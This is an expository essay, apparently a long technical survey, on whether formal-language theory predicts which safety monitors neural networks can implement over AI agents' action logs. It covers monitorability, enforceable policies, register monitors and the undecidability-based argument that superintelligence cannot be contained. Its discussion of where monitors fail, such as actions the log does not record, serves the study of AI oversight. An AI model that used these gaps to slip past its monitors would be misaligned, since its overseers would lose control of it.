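# How far the Chomsky hierarchy predicts what neural networks can compute and which safety monitors they can implement

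## Formal languages, machines and eight example rules

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages, which are sets of strings of symbols, into four levels by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. A machine with a fixed, finite number of states can recognise any language on the lowest level. The highest level requires a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. The linguist Noam Chomsky developed the hierarchy in the 1950s as candidate models for human language, and computer scientists adopted it as a basic way to classify what simple machines can do. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (Ackerman and Cybenko, 2020) traces its use on neural networks back to the early 1990s.

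The hierarchy bears on AI safety through monitors. An AI agent that deletes files, sends messages and runs programs leaves a log, a finite sequence of events written as symbols. A monitor reads the log as it grows and raises an alarm when the log breaks a rule, such as that no deletion may happen without an earlier approval. An exact monitor raises an alarm on every log that breaks the rule and on no other, however long the log. The monitor may itself be a neural network. If the hierarchy determined which languages a network can compute, a developer could tell from a rule's level in the hierarchy whether a network can monitor it exactly. This inference depends on several premises, only some of which are theorems.

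### Strings and languages

*Three Models for the Description of Language* (Chomsky, 1956) defines a language as a finite or infinite set of sentences, each of finite length, over a finite alphabet. The alphabet for an agent's log might contain the symbols "approve", "delete" and "send". A sentence, or string, is then one log, and a language is the set of logs that obey some rule. A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in it and no others.

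The definition sets no maximum length. This matters because, with a maximum, every language would be a finite list that a finite-state machine could store. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues point out in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) that a maximum length collapses many language classes into one. Chomsky granted in 1956 that a list is a trivial finite-state grammar, but he thought such a grammar was too complex to be of much use, and he held that a richer model is more revealing even when length is limited. Every real log ends, so any conclusion that depends on unbounded length deserves some suspicion.

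### Four machines and the gaps between them

A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states, including one starting state and some accepting states. A transition function δ takes the current state *s* and the next symbol *a* to a new state δ(*s*, *a*). The machine reads the string once, from left to right, and accepts if it ends in an accepting state. Its current state is its only memory. It can have any finite number of states, but the number must not grow with the length of the string. The languages that such machines recognise are called regular.

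Cristopher Moore's *Automata, languages, and grammars* (2015) explains the limits of these machines in terms of the information they must store. Two beginnings *u* and *v* are equivalent if, for every continuation *w*, *uw* is in the language exactly when *vw* is. A machine can use the same state for equivalent beginnings but needs different states for beginnings that aren't equivalent. The smallest machine therefore has exactly one state for each class of equivalent beginnings, and a language is regular if and only if the number of classes is finite, a result known as the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

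No finite-state machine can recognise the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by equally many b's. Suppose a machine with *k* states could. Among the *k* + 1 strings that consist of zero to *k* a's, two strings aⁱ and aʲ, with *i* and *j* different, must leave the machine in the same state, by the pigeonhole principle. If *i* b's are then added to each, the machine gives the same answer for both, although aⁱbⁱ belongs to the language and aʲbⁱ does not. This holds for every *k*, so adding states does not help. Chomsky's original argument was more general. If a sentence contains *m* separate pairs of positions in which changing the first member forces a change to the second, and all the first members come before all the second ones, then a finite-state grammar needs at least 2ᵐ states. The language of mirror-image strings contains such a sentence for every *m*,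 so no finite-state grammar can generate it.

A pushdown machine can recognise aⁿbⁿ. It is a finite-state machine with a stack, a store of unlimited depth where it can read only the top symbol, "push" a new one on top or "pop" the top one off. To check aⁿbⁿ, the machine pushes a token for each a, pops one for each b, and accepts if the stack ends up empty, while its states check that no a follows a b. With a different token for each type of bracket, it can also check that "([])" nests properly and "([)]" does not. The languages on this rung are called context-free because their grammars have rules that rewrite a single variable without regard to its neighbours. Recognising all of them requires nondeterministic pushdown machines, which may have several possible moves at once and accept if some series of choices leads to acceptance. This guessing lets pushdown machines recognise more languages,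 but it adds no power to finite-state machines, because a deterministic one can keep track of every state the guesses might have reached. The distinction matters for monitors because they have to commit to their moves as the log arrives.

A machine with a single stack cannot recognize copies, strings *ww* that consist of some word *w* written twice. After it pushes the first *w*, the symbol it needs to compare first is at the bottom of the stack. Popping returns *w* backwards, which lets the machine recognize mirror images instead.

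That is only the intuition. MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 5* uses the pumping lemma to prove that no cleverer use of the stack would work. For each context-free language there is a number *p* such that any string in the language of length *p* or more can be split into five parts *uvxyz*, where *v* and *y* are not both empty and *vxy* is at most *p* symbols long. Repeating *v* and *y* the same number of times, or removing both, always gives another string in the language. This works because a long string needs a derivation tree so tall that some variable appears twice on one path, and the piece between the two occurrences can be repeated or removed. The string 0ᵖ1ᵖ0ᵖ1ᵖ is a copy, but *vxy* is too short to touch both runs of 0s or both runs of 1s. Removing *v* and *y* therefore shortens some run while its partner keeps its length. The result is no longer a copy, so the copy language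 cannot be context-free.

A machine that can go back over its input can recognize copies. A linear-bounded automaton moves in both directions and can overwrite symbols, but only on the stretch of tape that the input occupies. It crosses off the first symbol of the first copy, moves to the second copy, crosses off the first symbol there if it matches, and returns to repeat the process with the next symbol. The languages these automata recognize are called context-sensitive, and Moore notes that they include many problems that computer scientists believe take exponential time.

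Unlike a linear-bounded machine, a Turing machine has an unlimited tape. It may accept, reject or run forever on a given input, so MIT OpenCourseWare distinguishes recognising a language from deciding it, which requires a machine that halts on every input. The set of programs that halt can be recognised but not decided. A Turing machine recognises it by running the program and accepting when it stops. If a program H could always tell whether a program *p* halts on an input *x*, we could build a program D that uses H to check whether *p* halts on its own text, then loops if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. Given its own text, D would halt exactly if H reports that it does not, so H cannot exist. A linear-bounded machine has only finitely many configurations on any one input, so an exhaustive search through them always ends. Every context-sensitive language is therefore decidable, which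 means the halting set belongs only to the top level of the hierarchy.

In *On certain formal properties of grammars*, Chomsky (1959) proved that each tighter restriction on grammars generates a proper subset of the languages that the looser one allows. But the hierarchy is only one way to order memory. A finite-state machine with a few counters, which it can raise, lower and test for zero, can recognise the strings with equally many a's, b's and c's, which no pushdown machine can do. Yet no machine with a fixed number of counters can check the nesting of two types of brackets in one pass with one step per symbol, because the number of possible bracket histories grows exponentially with length, while the number of counter settings grows only polynomially. Moore calls computational complexity a "heterarchy" for reasons like this.

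### Eight rules for an agent's log

Eight rules cover the whole range.

| Rule | What the log must satisfy | Place in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | No deletion unless an approval came earlier | Regular |
| Mode | No sending while the latest mode switch was to "restricted" | Regular |
| Toggle | No action while a lock has been toggled an odd number of times | Regular |
| Swap | After any series of swaps among five slots, no publishing of slot one while it holds the secret | Regular |
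| Release | Releases of a resource never outnumber its acquisitions | Context-free |
| Scope | Nested permissions of several types close in the reverse order of opening | Context-free |
| Copy | The executed command repeats the approved command symbol for symbol | Context-sensitive |
| Code | No submitted program would ever open a network connection when run | Undecidable |

The approval, mode and toggle rules each depend on one small fact about the past: whether an approval has occurred, which mode came last, or whether the number of toggles is odd. The swap rule depends on which slot holds the secret, so it has five states, one per slot. The drawing shows the swaps between neighbouring slots.

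```
     swap 1,2     swap 2,3     swap 3,4     swap 4,5
(1) <--------> (2) <--------> (3) <--------> (4) <--------> (5)
 |
 |  publish slot 1
 v
ALARM
```

The number in brackets is the slot that holds the secret. The six remaining swaps, such as 1 with 4, add direct arrows between the other pairs of states. A swap that does not involve the secret's slot leaves the state unchanged. If the secret starts in slot 3, the log "swap 3,5; swap 1,5; publish slot 1" takes the machine from state 3 to state 5, then to state 1, and then to the alarm. (To be a recogniser in the strict sense, the machine needs the alarm as a sixth state, which it never leaves.) The machine works the same way however long the log is.

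These four rules belong to the same class in the hierarchy, but they differ in other ways. The first approval settles the approval rule permanently, whereas in the toggle and swap rules a later event can always reverse the effect of an earlier one. One can enforce several regular rules at once, including these four, by running their machines side by side, which together form a larger finite-state machine.

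No finite-state machine can enforce the release rule, by the pigeonhole argument. Two different numbers of acquisitions, *i* and a larger *j*, must leave the machine in the same state, but *j* releases are lawful after *j* acquisitions and a violation after *i*. A single counter is enough to enforce the rule, and a stack can serve as a counter. The scope rule needs a stack rather than a single counter. It is the bracket language with permission types for brackets, except that a log may stop while some permissions are still open.

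A rule that combines two context-free rules may not be context-free itself. An example is the release rule applied to two resources at once. Some logs record several acquisitions of the first resource, then several of the second, then the releases of the first, then those of the second. The dependencies in these logs cross instead of nesting, and the pumping lemma shows that the combined rule is not context-free, although the rule for each resource is. Two counters can still enforce it. A designer who looked only at the rule's level in the hierarchy would therefore overestimate the difficulty of adding the second resource, which requires only one more counter.

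In the copy rule, a marker separates the approved command from the executed one. A pushdown machine still cannot check the rule. If it could, a nondeterministic pushdown machine could recognize copies without the marker by guessing where the marker belongs, and the pumping lemma rules that out. Moore notes that the complement of the copy language, the set of strings that are *not* copies, is context-free, because a nondeterministic pushdown machine can guess one position at which the halves differ and check only that one. Much the same holds for mismatched commands, so the set of logs that violate the copy rule is one level lower in the Chomsky hierarchy than the set of logs that obey it.

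The code rule is undecidable. Take any program P and write a second program that runs P with its network access blocked and opens a connection once P stops. The second program opens a connection if and only if P halts, so a monitor that decided the code rule would also solve the halting problem. No Turing machine can even recognise the logs that obey the rule, so the set of those logs lies outside the hierarchy. A Turing machine can recognise violations by running the submitted program and waiting for a connection. If another machine could recognise obedience, running the two in parallel until one accepts would decide the rule, which is impossible.

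### The parts of a neural network

A neural network computes a function that depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. To read a log, the network first turns each symbol into a vector, a short list of numbers. Each layer performs one round of computation on these vectors and passes the results to the next layer. The network's depth is its number of layers. If the depth is fixed, a log of ten events and a log of ten million pass through the same number of layers.

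A recurrent network reads the log one symbol at a time and updates its state after each symbol. Ackerman and Cybenko write the update as hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁), where hₜ is the new state, xₜ is the new symbol and hₜ₋₁ is the old state. This has the same form as the transition function δ, with vectors in place of named states, which partly explains why researchers turned to automata theory.

A transformer, the architecture behind current large language models, carries no such state from symbol to symbol. It processes all positions in parallel and moves information between them by attention. For each position, the network computes a query, a key and a value, all of which are vectors. To update a position, it multiplies that position's query by the key of every position it may attend to, which gives each one a score. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one and uses them to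 average the values. In the version that suits a growing log, a position may attend only to itself and earlier positions. A small network then transforms each position's vector separately, which completes the layer. Strobl and colleagues make the transformer a recogniser by adding an output step that turns the vector at one chosen position, usually the last, into a probability. The network accepts if the probability is at least one half.

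Precision is the number of bits with which the network stores each number, and theorems depend on it. A single number with unlimited digits can encode an entire log, and Strobl and colleagues observe that results allowing this have made recurrent networks look stronger than they are in practice. Too little precision has the opposite effect. Attention spread evenly over *n* positions gives each a weight of 1/*n*, which rounds down to zero at any fixed number of bits once *n* is large enough. Many theorists therefore let the number of bits grow slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of *n*.

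### The inference from rung to monitor

The best-known attempt to place each network architecture on the hierarchy is experimental. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks and argued that a task's level in the hierarchy predicts which architectures will generalise to inputs outside their training range. The paper is not about monitors, but applying its claim to rules over logs gives the following inference.

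1. A safety rule is a formal language, the set of logs that obey it.
2. The classes of the hierarchy are strictly nested.
3. Each network architecture sits on one rung.
4. No setting of the weights computes a rule above that rung.
5. So a learned monitor for such a rule is inexact.

People who reason this way usually rely on a converse as well, mostly without stating it:

6. A network can learn exactly any rule on or below its rung.

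Premise 2 is a theorem. Premise 1 holds for the eight rules by construction, but is much less clear for a rule such as "do not deceive the user". Premise 3 is doubtful because transformers recognise some languages that need counters but fail to recognise some regular ones. Delétang and colleagues report this mismatch themselves, citing earlier theory. Premise 4 concerns what some setting of the weights could represent, and is only as reliable as its assumptions about depth and precision.

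The conclusion in 5 is weaker than it may sound. A monitor is inexact if it errs on a single log of a billion events, and we can't infer from the argument how often it errs or how long a log must be before it does. Premise 6, the step from what weights could represent to what training finds, does not follow from any of the others. A network may well be able to represent a rule that training never finds. Yet a developer who gives a network the toggle rule or the swap rule because the rule is "only regular" is relying on premise 6 alone.

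## What a safety monitor has to decide, and what makes it exact

Under Premise 1, a safety rule is a formal language, the set of logs that obey it. A monitor has to answer while the agent is still running, so it has to identify the moment when a violation becomes final, after which nothing the agent does can undo it. Computer scientists developed the theory for programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems, and it applies to agents almost unchanged.

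### Bad prefixes and good prefixes

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model an execution of a program as an infinite sequence and a property as a set of such sequences. An agent's log is then a prefix, the finite part of the sequence that has happened so far. A prefix is bad if every possible continuation of it breaks the rule. A rule is a safety property if every sequence that breaks it has a bad prefix:

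> if σ ∉ P, then there is some *i* such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β.

Here P is the set of sequences that obey the rule, σᵢ is the first *i* events of σ, and β is any infinite continuation. Informally, a safety property means that some "bad thing" never happens. The definition requires only that the bad thing, if it occurs, happens at an identifiable point and cannot be remedied afterwards.

A liveness property, such as "the agent eventually files a report", has no bad prefixes, so every prefix has some continuation that obeys the rule. Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule is the intersection of one of each. For a rule P, let S be the set of sequences that have no bad prefix for P, which is a safety property containing P. Let L be the set of all sequences except those that are in S but not in P. The sequences in both S and L are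 exactly those in P. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose some prefix had no continuation in L. All its continuations would then be in S but outside P. But a prefix whose continuations are all outside P is bad, so none of them could be in S, which is a contradiction. Every violation of the safety part of a rule therefore appears in a finite log, but no finite log can establish a violation of the liveness part.

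A prefix is good if every continuation obeys the rule. In a co-safety property, also called a guarantee property, every sequence that obeys the rule has a good prefix. "The agent eventually files a report" is a co-safety property, because every continuation obeys the rule once the agent has filed a report. The approval rule (no deletion without an earlier approval) also has good prefixes. After the first approval, no continuation can break the rule, so a monitor can stop watching. But the approval rule isn't a co-safety property, because an agent that never asks for approval and never deletes anything obeys it without ever producing a good prefix.

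Researchers disagree about which rules count as "monitorable". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) compares the definitions, with proofs checked in the proof assistant Isabelle. The weakest definition requires only that at least one good or bad prefix exists. A stricter one requires that a verdict is still possible after any log, and every safety property meets it. The strictest requires every sequence to reach a verdict eventually, which holds only for rules that are both safety and co-safety properties. The rule that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement fails even the weakest definition, because after any log the agent might still acknowledge every request or might ignore the next one forever.

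Some rules are only partly monitorable. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives the example of a rule that one event must never occur and another must eventually occur. A monitor can catch the forbidden event, but no monitor can catch all violations, because no finite log proves that the required event will never occur. A monitor can catch every violation only if the rule is a safety property.

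### Safety properties at four levels

All eight example rules are safety properties. An approval that comes after the deletion does not repair the log. Under the toggle rule, the lock can return to its permitted state, but the action the agent took in the meantime stays in the log. The scope rule is a safety property because it lets a log stop while permissions are still open. Requiring every permission to close eventually would add a liveness part. The copy rule is a safety property only if an unfinished copy does not yet count as a violation. A log then becomes bad at the first symbol that differs from the approved command, or at an end marker that comes too early or too late. Under the code rule, a log becomes bad when the agent submits a program that would open a network connection, even though no algorithm can always tell whether a program would do this.

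The eight rules are spread over four levels: regular, context-free, context-sensitive and undecidable. So a rule can be a safety property without being regular, or vice versa. For example, a two-state machine can track whether a request is waiting for its acknowledgement, but no monitor can ever reach a verdict on whether all requests will receive one. A deadline removes the problem, because "every request receives an acknowledgement within a hundred events" has bad prefixes and a finite-state machine can count to a hundred.

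### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program's steps and terminating the program when it is about to break the policy. The mechanism has no access to the program's future or to what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce a policy exactly only if the policy is a safety property. The mechanism must evaluate each execution by itself and stop any execution whose steps so far violate the policy, since the program might end there.

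Policies on information flow fail this test, and premise 1 does not hold for them. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. That is a fact about the set of all possible executions, so no set of permitted logs can define the policy. A developer can replace the policy with a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as Schneider's example of forbidding the program to send messages after it has read a file, but the monitor then also stops harmless messages. "Do not deceive the user" probably has the same problem, because whether a statement deceives depends partly on what the agent would have written if it had had other information.

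Some safety properties can't be enforced. Suppose a policy forbids anyone from waiting more than a given number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment and can't be undone, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can prevent the violation by halting the program. Basin et al. (2012) generalise the point by separating actions that a mechanism can control from those it can only observe. In their setting, whether a designer can check in advance that a policy is enforceable depends on the policy's level in the Chomsky hierarchy. No algorithm can decide this for context-free policies. An algorithm can decide it for regular policies, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the known algorithms may take exponential time.

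Schneider specified enforceable policies with security automata. These are like finite-state machines, except that they may have infinitely many states and they reject by having no transition for the next symbol. The automaton for "no sending after a file read" has two states, one before the first read and one after it. The automaton checks each step before the program takes it. If it has a transition for that step, the program continues, and otherwise the program stops. Schneider allowed infinitely many states because some safety properties need them, but expected real security policies to need only modest storage.

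A more practical worry is whether the automaton's symbols cover every relevant action. The two-state automaton prevents messages after a file read only if its "send" symbol covers every way to send a message, including those that Schneider described as "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Similarly, an agent with access to a command line can delete a file with the delete command, but it can also overwrite the file or write a script that removes it later. A monitor that is exact on the log can still miss a deletion that the log does not record. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) distinguish two reasons why enforcement can fail: the mechanism may be unable to observe the events that matter, or it may lack the computational power to use what it observes. The Chomsky hierarchy bears only on the second.

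### Missed violations, false alarms and delay

Let B be the set of logs that violate a safety property, called its bad prefixes, and let A be the set of logs on which the monitor has raised an alarm. A missed violation is a log in B but not in A, and a false alarm is a log in A but not in B. The monitor is exact if A = B. Avoiding only one kind of error is easy, since a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms and one that always raises an alarm misses no violations.

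An alarm can also come late, and its delay is the number of events between the violation and the alarm. Strictly speaking, a monitor with any delay is not exact, because it misses the violation in a log that ends right after it. But a monitor that always raises the alarm a few events later is very different from one that never raises it. Ferrère, Henzinger and Saraç (2018), in *A Theory of Register Monitors*, say that a monitor with no delay works in real time.

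They show that a finite-state monitor never needs to delay its alarm. If it raises the alarm late, it first passes through states from which every path leads to the alarm within a limited number of events. Removing those states makes the alarm immediate. For other monitors, a delay may be convenient or unavoidable. In one of their examples, a monitor checks that a server uses the right key, and it compares the two keys only once the second is complete, not at the first wrong bit. Such a delay would be acceptable for the copy rule if the agent's command runs only after its last symbol has arrived.

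The delay in detecting an error may have no upper limit, even when detection is certain. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a system in which an error leaves no immediate trace but is always followed later by an event that reveals it. Yet for any number of steps D, in some execution the observer still cannot infer the error D steps after it occurred.

### How many prefixes a monitor must tell apart

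An exact monitor must be in different states after two prefixes of the log if some continuation would break the rule after one but not the other. If every pair among N prefixes differs in this way, the monitor needs at least N states, which takes at least log₂ N bits of memory. This lower bound comes from the Myhill–Nerode argument and holds whether the monitor is a neural network or a short program. A transformer rereads the log instead of carrying a state forward, so for a transformer the bound applies to the information it must be able to recover from the log.

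Under the release rule, releases may never outnumber acquisitions. Suppose logs have at most a million events. A prefix of exactly 500,000 events can contain any number *i* of acquisitions from 0 to 500,000, with no releases and all other events unrelated to the resource. If *i* is smaller than *j*, then *i* + 1 releases break the rule after *i* acquisitions but not after *j*, and the whole log still fits within a million events. The monitor therefore needs a separate state for each value of *i*, plus one for logs that have already broken the rule, which makes 500,002 states. Eighteen bits distinguish only 262,144 states, so the monitor needs 19. Giving the monitor its position in the log would not reduce this number, because all these prefixes have the same length.

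For the scope rule, suppose there are eight types of permission and twenty permissions are open. They could have been opened in 8²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ orders. Any two of these orders differ at some point in what the agent may close, so the monitor needs 60 bits, even though no log in this calculation has more than forty events. Including cases with fewer than twenty open permissions adds a fraction of a bit. For the copy rule with binary commands of length *n*, the monitor needs a separate state for each of the 2ⁿ possible commands, because only an identical copy may follow. That takes *n* bits.

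| Rule | States an exact monitor needs | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, mode or toggle | 3 | 2 |
| Swap | 6 | 3 |
| Release, up to a million events | 500,002 | 19 |
| Scope, 8 types, 20 open | at least 2⁶⁰ | 60 |
| Copy, *n* binary symbols | at least 2ⁿ | *n* |

The counts for the first three rows include the state after a violation. At realistic sizes, going from regular to context-free can take very little extra memory. Ordinary software can easily store a 19-bit counter or a 60-bit stack. The copy rule needs a lot of memory only if the commands are long.

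A small change in a rule's wording can matter more than moving up a level of the Chomsky hierarchy. The approval rule needs two working states if a single approval covers all deletions. If the agent needs a separate approval for each file, the monitor has to store which files have approval, which takes *m* bits for *m* files. If the supply of file names is unlimited, no finite-state machine is enough. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues study monitors for rules about this kind of data, and find a strict hierarchy among fragments of their logic that has no counterpart for regular rules.

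The table omits the code rule because the main difficulty in monitoring it is computation rather than memory. Between submissions, the monitor needs only one bit to record whether the agent has already submitted a program that would open a connection. But no algorithm can work out in general how to update that bit when a new program arrives. Counting prefixes gives a lower bound on memory but doesn't measure how hard the updates are to compute.

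### Counters, adders and stacks

Ferrère and colleagues used the same counting method to build a finer hierarchy for monitors. Their monitors have a finite set of states plus some registers that hold whole numbers, and they may carry out only a bounded number of operations per event. In the simplest version the registers are counters, which can only go up by one, and the monitor can test whether two of them are equal. The release rule then needs two counters, one for acquisitions and one for releases. (A single counter that can go down as well as up does the same work.)

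They proved that, for every *k*, *k* + 1 counters can monitor something that *k* counters cannot. Suppose an agent may not run more tests than builds, or more deployments than tests. Only the differences between the three totals matter, and the number of possible combinations of these differences after *n* events grows in proportion to *n*². A monitor with two counters can use only the difference between them, so the number of configurations it can distinguish grows in proportion to *n*. For long enough logs, there are more prefixes to tell apart than configurations, so the monitor needs a third counter. The same argument works for a chain of any length. In the Chomsky hierarchy, the rule with builds, tests and deployments is already above the context-free level, and longer chains stay on the same level however many counters they need.

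No fixed number of counters is enough for the copy rule, because the 2ⁿ commands of length *n* outnumber the counters' possible settings once *n* is large. No fixed number is enough for the nested brackets of the scope rule either. Registers that the monitor can add together are more powerful, because adding a register to itself doubles it. An adder monitor can store a binary command as a number by doubling the register for each symbol and adding one if the symbol is a 1. It stores the executed command the same way in a second register, then compares the two numbers. If the registers also allow subtraction and comparison of size, two of them can imitate a stack in real time, which is enough for the scope rule.

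Six adders are enough to monitor every safety property whose violations a Turing machine can detect. Some of the registers store the incoming log while the others simulate the Turing machine on it. The simulation can fall behind the log, so the alarm may come arbitrarily late. If the alarm has to be immediate, a fixed number of registers cannot check some rules, even if the registers can multiply. One such rule is that no key may appear twice. There are 2ⁿ keys of *n* bits, so the monitor would have to distinguish 2^(2ⁿ) sets of keys that the agent may already have used. A fixed number of registers can distinguish far fewer sets during the *n* events in which a new key arrives. A linear-bounded machine can easily check both this rule and the copy rule because it can go back over its input, so the two rules are on the same level of the Chomsky hierarchy. But the rule against repeated keys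 is far harder than the copy rule for a monitor that reads each event once.

Later work uses such machines for more than raising alarms. The monitors in *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) output a value at every step, and those in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) output an interval of numbers. For such quantities, a designer can trade precision against the number of registers rather than require an exact yes or no.

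### The rule sets the demand, not the agent

A monitor for the approval rule doesn't have to be as powerful as the agent it watches. An agent that can write and run any program has the power of a Turing machine, but the monitor only has to raise an alarm if a deletion comes before the first approval. It needs only two working states for this, however complicated the computation that led to the deletion. It doesn't need a model of the agent either. Bollig notes that runtime verification applies to black-box systems, which an observer knows only through their executions.

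Predicting what the agent will do is much harder. Hamlen and colleagues consider the policy that a program may never write to a disk's boot sector, which they represent as the first 512 cells of memory. Deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program obeys this policy is as hard as the halting problem, and therefore undecidable. A monitor can enforce the policy without deciding this in advance, by checking the address of each write just before it happens.

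Waiting until a program runs to catch a problem has disadvantages. A monitor may interrupt a task halfway and leave the developer to undo the first half, whereas an earlier check finds the problem before any work begins. The monitor also gives no information about executions that have not happened.

Knowing an agent's limits can reduce the computational power its monitor needs. If the surrounding software never lets an agent hold more than twenty permissions at once, the scope rule becomes regular for that agent, so a finite-state machine can check it, although that machine has more than 2⁶⁰ states. However powerful the agent is, its monitor never needs more power than the rule requires, because an exact monitor for the rule already judges every possible log correctly.

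### What undecidability rules out and what it permits

The code rule again requires prediction, because whether a log breaks it depends on what a submitted program would do later. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that this problem is very general. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The proof generalises the one for the code rule. Suppose that a program which runs forever and does nothing lacks the property, while some program Q has it. (If the idle program has the property, the argument works for the opposite property.) For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P without any visible effect and then behaves like Q. This new program has the property exactly if P halts.

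The theorem rules out a procedure that always gives an answer, is never wrong, and works for every program in a language as powerful as a Turing machine. It does not apply to properties of a program's text or to what the program does within a fixed time. Hamlen and colleagues point out that an algorithm can decide whether a program stops within 100 steps by trying every input the program could read in that time.

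A developer who gives up one of these requirements has several options for the code rule, one of which is to accept delay. The monitor runs each submitted program in isolation, with a simulated network, and raises an alarm if the program tries to connect. If there are several programs or possible inputs, it takes turns among them. This monitor never raises a false alarm, and it eventually catches every violation if it keeps running. But no algorithm can compute a limit on the delay. If one could, the monitor could wait that long and declare the program safe if it had not tried to connect, which would decide the rule.

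Another option is to restrict the language. If the language has no instruction that reaches the network, directly or through other software, every program obeys the rule. If it allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, every program halts. The monitor can then check a program that takes no input by running it until it halts and seeing whether it connects.

Conservative analysis keeps the full language but produces false alarms. The analyser accepts a program only if it can establish that the program is safe, and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. For many purposes this is the right error to make, but if the analyser rejects too many useful programs, developers will want to switch it off.

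In proof-carrying code, as Schneider describes it, whoever submits a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the policy, and a simple checker verifies the proof before the program runs. Checking a proof always ends, even when finding one is hard, and for some policies a compiler can produce the proof automatically. No proof system can cover every harmless program without also accepting harmful ones. If one could, a search through all proofs would recognise exactly the harmless programs, which no Turing machine can do.

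A developer can also change the program instead of judging it, which Hamlen and colleagues call program rewriting. For the boot-sector policy, the rewriter inserts a check before every step, and the new program stops if the next step would write to the protected cells. Programs that obey the policy behave as before. Rewriting can also enforce some information-flow policies. Suppose a directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret. The rewriter changes every program so that directory listings omit the file. It does not need to determine whether the original program would have reacted to the file, which no monitor could determine.

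### From undecidability to the impossibility of AI safety

Alfonseca et al. (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* that undecidability makes total containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, impossible in principle. They assume that such an AI would contain a program that includes every program a universal Turing machine can run, on input that may be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating that program, which they hold to be impossible in theory and in practice. Their argument is a reduction from the halting problem, like the one for the code rule, with harm to humans in place of a network connection. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* presented the result to the public and added that people might not notice when such machines arrive, because deciding whether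 a machine surpasses human intelligence belongs to the same class of problems.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on the foundations of safety. An earlier reply, in Pearson's (2016) article about a draft of the same paper in the magazine Motherboard, was that people may still be able to build an algorithm that behaves properly to begin with, even if one algorithm can't predict another. Alfonseca answered that nobody could feasibly guarantee that a superintelligent AI would be harmless, if one can exist at all.

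The replies are right about what Rice's theorem covers. It shows that no single procedure can judge all programs, but a developer needs a guarantee for only one program and can choose which. The theorem allows a developer to start with components that have been proven safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. Alfonseca's answer may still be true, but it is a judgement about engineering that does not follow from the halting problem. Current language models give it some support, since their behaviour comes from training and no proof of safety comes with the weights.

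Waiting for the forbidden event works less well for harm than for deletions, because a log has a symbol for "delete" but none for "harm". An agent's message may also cause harm days after the agent sent it, when the monitor can no longer prevent it. Someone therefore has to translate "do no harm" into rules about events that a monitor can detect in time, and those rules will either miss some harms or forbid some harmless acts.

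A neural network with a fixed number of weights, fixed precision and bounded memory is not a universal Turing machine, because it has only finitely many configurations. If the set of possible inputs at each step is also finite, an exhaustive search could in principle decide whether the network ever produces a forbidden output. There are far too many configurations to search in practice, but the question is still decidable. An agent that can write to unlimited external storage is not restricted to finitely many configurations, and the halting problem applies to it in full.

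## What a network of fixed depth can compute

According to premise 3, each network architecture sits on one rung of the Chomsky hierarchy. The transformer is the natural one to test first, because current language models use it and because it carries no state from one symbol to the next. Theorists now mostly compare it with Boolean circuits rather than automata. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this work and explains why. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts languages by the power of grammars and automata, which suits models that step from state to state, such as recurrent networks. A transformer instead makes a fixed number of parallel passes over the whole input, like a circuit of fixed depth.

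### Circuits and their classes

A Boolean circuit consists of gates joined by wires, with no loops. Its inputs are bits, each gate computes a simple function of the bits that reach it, and one gate gives the output. The usual gates are AND, OR and NOT. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of those gates a signal passes through on the longest route from any input bit to the final gate. Gates on the same level can compute at the same time, so depth corresponds to the time a perfectly parallel machine would need.

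Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so recognising a language takes a family of circuits, one for each input length. (A log can be turned into a string of bits by giving each type of event a short binary code.) Without further conditions, the circuits in a family need not resemble each other, so a family could answer an undecidable question about the number *n* by having the right answer built into the circuit for length *n*. A uniformity condition excludes such families by requiring a simple procedure that writes out the circuit for any given *n*. A transformer uses the same weights at every length, so uniform families are the fair comparison.

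Three classes matter here. In all of them, the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

- AC0 circuits have constant depth and use NOT gates together with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs.
- TC0 circuits may also use majority gates with any number of inputs.
- NC1 circuits have a depth proportional to the logarithm of *n*, but their AND and OR gates take only two inputs.

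Every AC0 language is in TC0 by definition. Every TC0 language is in NC1, because a tree of two-input gates can count the 1s among its inputs in logarithmic depth. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so an NC1 circuit with a million inputs may have a depth of some constant multiple of 20. The depth of a TC0 circuit must stay within the same bound for a million inputs as for ten.

### From a forward pass to a circuit

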